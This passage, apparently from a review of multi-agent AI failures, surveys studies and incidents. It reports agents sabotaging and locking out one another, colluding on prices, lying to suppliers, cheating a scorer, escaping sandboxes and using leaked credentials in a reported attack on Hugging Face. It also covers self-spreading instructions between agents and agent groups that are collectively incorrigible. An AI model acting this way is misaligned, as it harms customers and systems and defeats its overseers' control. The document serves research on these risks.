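| Remedy | Agents accepting the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Marking genuine pages as official | 83% |
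| Reminding agents to judge the evidence for themselves | 80% |
| Publishing articles that refute the claim | 57% |
| Sending every agent a correction | 28% |

General advice to be careful had little effect. Telling every agent that a particular claim was false worked much better, but more than a quarter of them still believed it afterwards. This approach also requires someone to discover that the claim is false first.

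Anthropic tested whether an agent can detect a lying source without being warned. The agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. Because the reports overlapped, the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them. Newer models did better. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

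More suspicious agents would be harder to deceive, but they would also be more likely to ignore a colleague who knows better. In a related experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, and the facts that favored the right one were split between them, so the group had to believe members who contradicted the apparent consensus. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17 to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

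### Instructions and goals that spread

An error spreads because agents happen to reuse it, while an instruction can also include a request to pass it on. Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration of this with malicious instructions that copied themselves from agent to agent, like a computer virus.

The most detailed study of such spread is *Mind Viruses* by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), who used an automated search to find messages that would make agents adopt an idea and pass it on. They tested the messages in teams of six coding agents and in long chains of brief meetings between two agents. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. Some teams stopped programming and began planning software to translate whale calls. In the chains, some ideas survived ten meetings, but agents retold many of them in their own words until little of the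 original was left.

According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, an idea tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that a meeting passes the idea on. In the chains, agents that had written an idea into their own standing instructions passed it on in 55% of attempts, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17% and would need about six.

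The study nevertheless concludes that the danger is limited for now. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and some models rejected them altogether. Agents busy with a task often forgot to pass the idea on. A short paragraph in an agent's instructions warning of self-spreading ideas gave almost complete protection, and some of the warned agents talked infected ones out of the idea. In a copy of a social network for agents, messages found by the same search failed to spread. The researchers also examined real activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas, but none was very successful.

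Anderson reads this as evidence that such spread is currently easy to mitigate, but adds that it may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise among real agents. The OpenAI case supports that caution. The agents there shared methods that seemed useful and a wrong belief about the scorer. Neither looks much like a doctrine that includes instructions to spread it, so a warning against self-spreading ideas might not have made an agent suspicious of them.

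Messages are even harder to filter when they do not mention what they transmit. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave the first of six agents a hidden bias towards a particular animal and had the agents talk in a chain. No message in the runs they analysed named the animal. When the bias was towards lions, the first agent afterwards named the animal about 20 times as often as it did after comparable conversations without the bias, and the last agent about twice as often. The effect on the sixth agent was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

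In a chain of three agents, a similar bias changed the average share of truthful answers by one percentage point or less. The study used two small open models, and each agent had only one new contact, so the bias could not spread from one agent to several others. Weckbecker and colleagues show that a hidden bias can survive several retellings, but not that it could take over a large network.

Harmful behaviour can pass between agents more readily than these results suggest. Wu and colleagues gave four models 20 ordinary tasks, and the models did something harmful in 0 to 5% of them. When an agent took over work in which a harmful action was already under way, it carried the action out in 40 to 95% of cases, more often than when the researchers asked for the same action directly. An agent that almost never starts a harmful action may therefore still continue one that another agent started.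 The researchers prepared the harmful beginnings themselves and tried each case once, so the experiment covers a single step and does not show a cascade.

Agents can also pass problems on to agents that run later. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, found that agents instructed to pursue a harmful goal passed it to later, ordinary agents through saved notes in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% when the instructions described only values.

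### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented precedent is from the US stock market, where automated traders interacted long before language models existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main share indices, already down by more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast.

Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program handling the sale was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

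High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them. With few other buyers, they traded the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, until an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

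A correlated failure then disrupted trading in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price movement, which is a sensible precaution for any one firm. The movement triggered many of these pauses at once, and some firms withdrew from the market altogether. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes before.

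How much the fund's sale contributed to the crash is still disputed. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the sale made up less than 9% of the volume while it lasted, and that the fund sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017) found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Their usual trading still contributed to the crash under unusual conditions. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and the futures regulator said that this had contributed to the crash. The official report of 2010 does not mention him. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders mattered remains unclear.

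The comparison with language-model agents is useful because ordinary, individually reasonable rules combined to produce a result that nobody wanted. But the comparison is limited. The trading programs reacted to prices and volumes, whereas language-model agents exchange text and can pick up one another's methods, beliefs and goals. Thousands of agents may also run on one model, while the trading firms had their own competing programs.

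Recovery was also easier in 2010, because once trading resumed, investors who thought shares had become too cheap had a reason to buy, which pushed prices back up. Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that nothing similar corrects a false belief in an agent's memory. A futures exchange can also pause trading for everyone at once, and it keeps a time-stamped record of every order. When agents interact across several companies' systems, there is usually no single way to stop them all and no shared record of what they did.

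## Conflict and collusion between agents

The trading programs of 2010 worked for separate firms, and none was responsible for the market as a whole. Agents that meet in a shared codebase or an online marketplace are in a similar position. Even if each agent's goal is reasonable, the agents may come into conflict if their goals are incompatible. Agents that are supposed to compete may find it more profitable to collude.

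### Three agents and one program

Anthropic set up a conflict of this kind after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It told three agents built on the same Claude model to convert a Python program on a shared computer to another programming language. All three could change the files on that computer, and each was given a different language, so any agent that succeeded would undo the others' work. Anthropic did not tell the agents about one another. It ran the experiment 120 times with each model and observed each run for four hours.

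Agents on every model soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them and responded with sabotage. They locked one another out of the shared computer, repeatedly stopped one another's programs and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. One agent reasoned that a lockout might harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against the prospect of an endless fight.

A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Some runs never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and meant no harm. Many then removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in.

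The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some runs one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. If the program had been serving customers, they could have lost service before the truce.

In some truces, the agents also made a decision that people should have made. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents conceded and abandoned what their users had asked for.

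The mistake was to give all three orders at once. None of them was wrong in itself, and any one of the agents could presumably have done the conversion peacefully alone. Anderson expects that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, subtler mistakes will be enough to start a conflict, even among agents meant to cooperate.

### How a pricing game works

Competing sellers pose the opposite problem, because customers are worse off if the sellers cooperate too much. Economists study this with the Bertrand game, in which several sellers of similar products repeatedly set their prices at the same time and see the results after each round. Most buyers choose a cheaper product, but some prefer a particular seller even at a higher price.

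The table shows one day's profits in a market with four sellers. It uses the demand formula from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), scaled so that each item costs the seller $10 and 100 people a day consider buying one.

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| All four charge $13.31 | $81 | $81 |
| All four charge $20.54 | $201 | $201 |
| A charges $15, the rivals $20.54 | $342 | $79 |
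| All four charge $15 | $121 | $121 |

The competitive price is $13.31. When all four shops charge it, none can earn more by changing its own price alone, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. A single owner of all four shops would charge $20.54, or 54% more, and the share of people who buy nothing would rise from about 2% to 24%.

When everyone charges $20.54, seller A can make an extra $141 in a day by cutting its price to $15. But if its rivals match the cut from the next day on, A earns $121 a day instead of $201. After two days of matched prices, A has lost more than it gained. A seller that expects this response may therefore keep its price high without discussing it with anyone. Economists call this tacit collusion, as opposed to a cartel, whose members agree explicitly.

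In Anthropic's version of the game, three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

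Anthropic describes both results as collusion. The evidence is much stronger for the agents with a private channel, because sellers with identical costs also charge identical prices when they compete. Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above the competitive level.

### From learning algorithms to language models

Economists had already found tacit collusion in much simpler software. In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested programs that used Q-learning to set prices. Each program kept a score for every price it could charge, tried out prices and adjusted the scores according to the profit. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price below the other's, the other responded with cuts too, and both later returned to the high price.

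Critics doubted that this would happen in practice. Q-learning needs long and costly training, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, found little evidence that firms use it widely to set prices. The training obstacle may be temporary, since *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes more advanced algorithms that sometimes learn to collude much faster.

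Language models remove the obstacle because they can set prices without further training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They instructed the agents in everyday language to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could see past prices and keep notes, but could not exchange messages. Over 42 runs of 300 rounds each, the agents typically ended up charging well above the competitive price.

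Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected the results considerably. In half of the runs, the instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales volume. Prices in those runs were clearly lower, though still above the competitive level. Without the reminder, profits were close to those of a monopoly.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then raised their prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. The effect is small, but it suggests that this fear was one cause of the high prices. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2. For a product that cost $1, the agents charged $1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of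 $1.92.

Businesses could make collusion more stable without meaning to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that instructions optimised for profit produced more stable collusion, which carried over to new markets. Replacing a colluding agent may not help. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), three of five pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents settled into collusion. Replacing one seller with a new agent mostly ended the collusion, but only because the new agents' opening prices were even higher than a monopolist's.

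### High prices without a cartel

Agents may also charge too much because they misjudge the market. To distinguish this from collusion, Tran and Yu (2026, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*) copied a running market and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price. In a working cartel, the rival should respond more strongly than its own immediate profit would justify, and the price cut should be unprofitable.

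The researchers tested nine language models in the pricing game without extra training, and only GPT-5.2, in the set-up used by Fish and colleagues, responded in this way. Only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Several other models seemed to be guided by the size of the numbers. When the researchers multiplied every amount by ten, which makes no economic difference, these agents priced differently relative to the competitive level. One very small model charged so much that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

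Tran and Yu argue that an enforced cartel needs a different remedy from an agent that misreads its market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) supports them with a model in which Q-learning firms can lock in high prices without punishing anyone, so a test for punishment finds nothing. Keppo and colleagues are right that prices are what matter when deciding whether customers lost money. But anyone who has to stop the overcharging also needs to know whether the agents would retaliate against a cheaper seller, which prices alone do not show.

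### Vending-Bench Arena

Agents that can talk to one another have formed open cartels in a business simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to make as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

Some earlier Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help its models withstand hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs, which runs the test, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the model still takes part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and that it made less money than they did.

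Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. A later model, Opus 5, made record profits while inventing supplier bids and breaking truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that none of the three models colluded, though all three deceived their suppliers.

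Those September results come from only four Arena games, but the sequence suggests that the tendency to form cartels depends heavily on training and can appear or disappear between versions. A company that updates the model behind its pricing agent therefore cannot rely on a test of the old one. The training that Anthropic removed also illustrates a trade-off that worries Anderson, which is that teaching agents to resist exploitation may teach them to exploit others.

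### Facts that only one agent knows

Agents that share a goal can still do badly as a group if they agree too easily. In an Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents mostly chose the wrong option. The experiment was a "hidden profile" test, which psychologists also use with groups of people. In such a test, four agents might have to hire one of two candidates. All four know the same three good things about Ann, and each knows a different good thing about Ben. Each agent sees three points for Ann and one for Ben, although together they have four for Ben. They will choose him only if they mention what they alone know and believe what the others add.

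In 400 trials per model, the groups discussed hiring, investment and property decisions like this and then voted on two options. Only the Mythos 5 groups were right more often than the 50% expected by chance, so the facts that everybody shared misled the groups of every other model.

Anthropic compares this with human groups, in which people often fail to mention a fact that only they know, or stop pressing it once the others agree with one another. It also points out that human institutions do not rely on everyone being a good judge of the truth. For example, courts protect lone witnesses and people who lie risk damaging their reputations, but agents have few equivalent safeguards.

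An investigator would have to compare transcripts to explain such a decision, because the missing fact would be in one and the vote it should have changed would be in another.

### Identical models and real markets

Most of these experiments put copies of one model into a simple game, so their results may not apply to real companies, which have different models, data and aims. Copies may find it unusually easy to predict one another, but they do not always cooperate well. In one of Anthropic's games, agents did best by cooperating but could gain by betraying the others. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

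Keppo and colleagues tested several kinds of difference with agents built on open models:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that wants profit now | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data about the market | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
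| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in aims and information weakened collusion considerably, as did having four or five sellers. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

Buying agents from different suppliers may do little to prevent collusion. Lee built markets of four sellers from inexpensive Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixed markets were on average about as collusive as single-model markets, and only the mixture of all four models was significantly less so. The Claude result also shows that adding a fourth seller is not always enough to restore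 competition.

Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did. We would expect this if the programs were responding to each other, although the researchers could not see inside them. Lee also cites research that found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion.

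Companies began using language models for pricing more recently than other software. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, as companies that have adopted generative AI for this purpose. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such uses were too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The petrol station evidence makes it plausible that software can raise prices together outside the laboratory, but it cannot show how often language models do so. There is even less evidence of real conflicts, since Anthropic mentions the behaviour that inspired its experiment without describing it.

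### Why price matching is hard to call an incident

Suppose the four shops in the payoff table use pricing agents that settle at $20.54. Each shop told its agent to maximise profit, and each agent looked only at public prices. The owners may even have tried to avoid collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into a cartel, it replied that it would not help with that. A merchant and all its competitors could be reassured by this answer and still end up charging high prices.

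The shops have probably broken no rule. *Learning to Charge More* notes that coordination without communication is generally lawful, and that US cases over pricing algorithms have so far relied on some kind of agreement. The shops' pricing could still count as an incident, because the OECD defines incidents by the harm they cause, including financial loss. But someone has to establish the harm first. A buyer who pays $20.54 can't tell that the competitive price is $13.31, because no shop charges it. An economist would have to estimate it from costs and demand, and might conclude that the shops just have high costs.

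It is also unclear which agents a report should name. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to push prices up, but it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that priced slightly below it. A report that named only the seller that led the increase would omit the sellers that gained most from it.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) suggests that regulators may need to examine agents' instructions, reasoning and responses to earlier prices, as well as the prices they set. That seems sensible given how much a few words changed Fish and colleagues' results, although Tran and Yu found that an agent's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what it will do. Companies may also face pressure to keep records of this information. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, warned in 2026 that "the model did it" does not count as compliance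 with competition law.

In Anthropic's simulated market with a private channel, an investigator could easily have found evidence of collusion, because the messages contained an agreement on minimum prices, its date and the names of those who made it. In the market without the channel, the investigator would have had only a list of matching prices.

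## Whether the interaction caused the failure

An interaction failure is a bad outcome that would not have happened, or would have been much less likely, if the same agents had been unable to affect one another. Whenever many agents take part in a harmful event, it can be unclear whether their interaction caused it. For example, sellers' prices can match because their agents respond to one another or because each agent misreads the market in the same way. Messages between the agents are not enough to prove an interaction failure, because some of the agents might have caused the same harm alone.

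### A test for interaction failures

The test is to compare two versions of the same situation. Both have the same agents, tasks and budgets, but only in one can the agents affect one another. The interaction effect is the difference in the probability of harm:

interaction effect = P(harm when connected) − P(harm when disconnected)

Both probabilities are for the whole group. A thousand isolated agents have a thousand chances to go wrong, so comparing a connected group with a single agent would confuse the effect of interaction with the effect of having more agents.

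Suppose a harm requires two discoveries, a server's address and its password. Each of 1,000 agents has a 0.001 chance of making each discovery, and all the discoveries are independent. An isolated agent has a 0.001² chance of making both, or one in a million. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 isolated agents makes both is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or about 0.1%.

If the agents share what they find, one can supply the password and another the address. Each of the 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding the password, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance is the same for the address, so the group has both with a probability of 0.632², or about 40%. Without sharing, a single agent would have to find both, and the chance that any of them does is about 0.1%. Sharing therefore makes the harm about 400 times as likely.

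The result depends on how many discoveries the harm needs and on the assumption of independence:

| Assumption | Isolated agents | Agents that share | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent discoveries | 0.1% | 40% | 40 points |
| One discovery is enough | 63% | 63% | none |
| Half the agents that make one discovery also make the other | 39.4% | 48.7% | 9 points |
| All agents make exactly the same discoveries | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | none |

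If one discovery is enough to cause harm, 1,000 agents are far more dangerous than one, but only because there are more of them. Sharing discoveries also adds less danger if an agent skilled enough to find the password can usually find the address too, because it needs the others less. Sharing adds no danger if all the agents find the same things.

Connected agents may also change what they do, so the interaction effect can be negative. They can divide the work or stop one another, as when one of OpenAI's agents vetoed another's plan to email a dataset's owner. They can also hinder one another. When Anthropic had groups of 80 agents build a computer game, two older Claude models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them.

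### Connected and independent agents in search of software flaws

Anthropic came close to running this test when it compared two ways of finding security flaws. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were genuine and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. With the Mythos Preview model, the connected agents found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (small pieces of text). The independent agents found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million tokens.

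Much of this gap comes from differences in token budget and search area. The connected agents found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so they would have found about 64 in 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws they found lay outside the code that the independent agents had to search. Excluding those leaves roughly 32 flaws for the connected agents against 21 for the independent ones, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable per token.

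The experiment is therefore weak evidence of an interaction effect. It also doesn't isolate the effect of interaction, because only the connected agents could choose where to look, and independent agents with the same freedom might have done better. However, the two methods found only 12 flaws in common, and the connected agents built their own tools and specialised. Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to prevail in future.

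The forum may also have helped so little because a single discovery is usually enough to expose a flaw in one piece of code. Anderson argues that real attacks benefit more from coordination because attackers can combine findings and do more before the defenders respond.

### Why a group of safe agents may be unsafe

Developers still test most models one agent at a time. Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together, because an agent's behaviour depends on what it receives, and other agents can give it things that its tests did not include. Suppose one agent at a clinic can read patients' records but cannot send email, while another can send email but cannot open the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they leak one if the first saves a summary of it in a shared folder and the second attaches that summary to a newsletter.

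People can exploit this. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a hacking group divided a harmful operation into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents.

A group of agents can also lack a safety property that every member has. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. They build on a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or shut itself off. The agent has a reason to wait if it is unsure whether its action would do good or harm. For example, if the action is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, then on average acting at once is worth 0 and waiting is worth 5, because a sensible person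 would allow the action only if it were good.

In their main illustration, two countries' agents detect a threat to undersea cables. The table gives the payoff to agent A, then to agent B:

| | B acts | B waits | B shuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A shuts off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B has shut itself off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. B does the same if A is off, so each agent is corrigible on its own. When both agents are running, the best outcome is for both to wait. But if A expects B to act, it gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting, so both acting is also a Nash equilibrium, like the competitive price in the pricing game. Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if it has any equilibrium in which an agent would rather not wait.

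A group that is incorrigible by this definition may still behave well. With these payoffs, and assuming B will not shut itself off, A does better by waiting unless it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to act. The danger is greatest when each country's developers have taught their agent to assume the worst about the other.

The agents do not have to be rivals. In the general model they share the same payoff, but each allows for the chance that the person approving its action will make a mistake. An agent then waits only if it is unsure enough about the action. In one numerical example, it waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.4 waits. If the two agents' actions are worth an extra 0.15 when both take place, and the same agent expects the other to act, it values its own action at 0.55 and no longer waits.

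If the values of the actions add up, corrigibility carries over to the group, however many agents there are. Agrawal and colleagues show that even small departures from additivity can prevent this. Their results are purely theoretical, and most concern two agents that choose once, at the same time, without communicating. Communication might help agents agree to wait, or it might let one manipulate the other.

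### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

The best experimental evidence comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents built on the same model. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client, for example on how to raise a regional bank's profits. The researchers based these ten on real cases of US regulators acting against companies. The other two were to program a news recommender and a system that decides which patients to treat for sepsis.

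With Anthropic's Opus 4.1, the organisations did better commercially but worse ethically. For the consultancy, the ethics score measured how well a proposal fitted the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. For the programs, it depended on how much misinformation the recommender selected and how many sepsis cases the treatment system missed.

Single agents refused the consultancy tasks more often than organisations of agents did, and refusals received the top ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores. Excluding refusals, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher on a seven-point scale. Human raters who did not know the source of each proposal also rated the organisations' proposals as less ethical.

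The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole plan. Second, objections did not change the result. Agents ignored colleagues' emails about ethical problems and left those colleagues out of later messages. In one programming run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

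A newer model closed most of the gap in two of the three settings. The table shows how much higher single agents scored on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

In the recommender task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in an organisation, so the gap between the two settings stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap with two GPT models. One of them, GPT-5-mini, struggled even to send emails in the right format.

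These experiments compare an organisation of agents with one agent, not with the same number of agents working separately, so they do not measure the effect of interaction exactly. But adding agents that work separately probably would not lower the average ethics score. The results are good evidence that a developer cannot infer an organisation's behaviour from tests of one agent, though they do not show that organisations always behave worse.

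### The dispute over the Hugging Face case

People who have studied the attack on Hugging Face disagree about how much the interaction mattered. One view is that the attack was a case of cheating models and weak security at a very large scale. Chaos Labs quotes OpenAI's Wallace as saying, "Frontier models really like to cheat," and traces the attack to a model stuck on an impossible task.

OpenAI's technical report contains evidence for this view. On 8 May, four days before the first known note to another agent, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through the package repository to reach the internet. On 13 May, another used a Hugging Face user's exposed login token to look for a missing file, and OpenAI mentions no help from other agents. During the July tests, two agents independently took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. The security failures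 also went beyond the shared repository. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

The AI Security Institute's case partly supports this view. The agents in that case also interacted, for example by reusing one another's accounts, but the institute attributes the attack on a real project mainly to a single Mythos 5 agent. If one determined agent is enough to cause an attack, running tens of thousands of agents makes one likely even when they cannot communicate.

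The other view is that the agents did things together that they could not have done separately. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. A single agent could not have run some of the experiments, such as those on the scorer, because other agents had to receive the results.

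Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* having at first assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several sub-agents. The inquiry instead found large teams of separate agents whose projects outlasted individual runs.

The attack also combined findings from different agents, much as with the password and the address. According to OpenAI, agents posted a login credential from Hugging Face's production systems on the message board. An agent in a separate run used that credential to obtain others for cloud storage, then reported back on the board.

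The milestones are weaker evidence about the attack than they first appear. They mostly concern the agents' efforts to deceive the scorer and do not include the intrusion at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues say that without further experiments it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents. They also warn that the AI agents they used to read the transcripts may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was. A single agent found both the login details and the flaw in Hugging Face's server, two of the attack's early discoveries, although it seems to have started looking because of a request on the board.

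The board probably affected agents' willingness to attack as well as their ability. Anderson thinks the swarm made individual agents' misbehaviour worse, because some justified continuing by pointing to their peers. He acknowledges that it is unclear how strong this influence was. But seeing the attack discouraged some agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* quotes one that reasoned, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

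Much of the disagreement depends on which harm is meant. The interaction probably had little effect on whether an agent would use somebody's exposed login details, since one had already done this in May. It probably had a much larger effect on whether agents would gain control over parts of Hugging Face's systems, because several agents supplied important steps and hundreds took part. Weak security does not rule out an interaction failure, since the shared repository was a weakness partly because it let the agents reach one another.

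### A rerun that could settle it

OpenAI could measure the effect by rerunning the same model with the same tasks, instructions and budgets in a sealed simulation of its own systems, Hugging Face and the relevant parts of the internet. All the agents would share one package repository in half of the reruns, and each would have a private copy in the other half. Removing the repository would spoil the comparison, because the agents also used it to reach the internet. The isolated agents would also need private copies of the simulated websites, since some of the original agents exchanged files through outside services.

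Two further versions would help explain any difference. One would give a few isolated agents very large budgets to test the claim that even a long-running agent could not have done as much alone. The other would show isolated agents a message board on which their peers appeared to be joining an attack but shared no useful findings. This would separate the influence of peers from the value of their discoveries.

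Each group would count as one observation, however many agents it contained, because its members influence one another. If the true chances of harm were 40% and 0.1%, as in the example with two independent discoveries, ten groups of each kind would almost certainly show a difference. If they were 48.7% and 39.4%, a standard statistical test would need about 440 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recording how many agents try to attack and how far they get, as well as whether the attack succeeds, would take fewer resources than running that many groups.

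The main obstacle is access to the model. OpenAI says that after the incident it deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents and restricted research access to it. Wijk and colleagues could not query it during their investigation. Outsiders could run the experiment with other models, but those might be more or less likely to cheat or to help one another.

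## Classifying multi-agent failures

Rerunning the agents in isolation can show that their interaction caused a harm, but not what kind of failure it was. Several groups have published classifications since the start of 2025, but these are hard to compare because they classify different things. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that errors, harms and risks are not interchangeable. For example, if two agents together leak a patient's records, the leak would be a loss of privacy in a list of harms but might not appear in a list of errors, because neither agent made one.

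### Sorting by the agents' goals

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. This gives three failure modes:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people do not want them to.

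The report draws on real events, earlier research and a few experiments by its 44 authors. In one experiment, they trained one model on the US rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. This was miscoordination because both models were trying to let the vehicle through.

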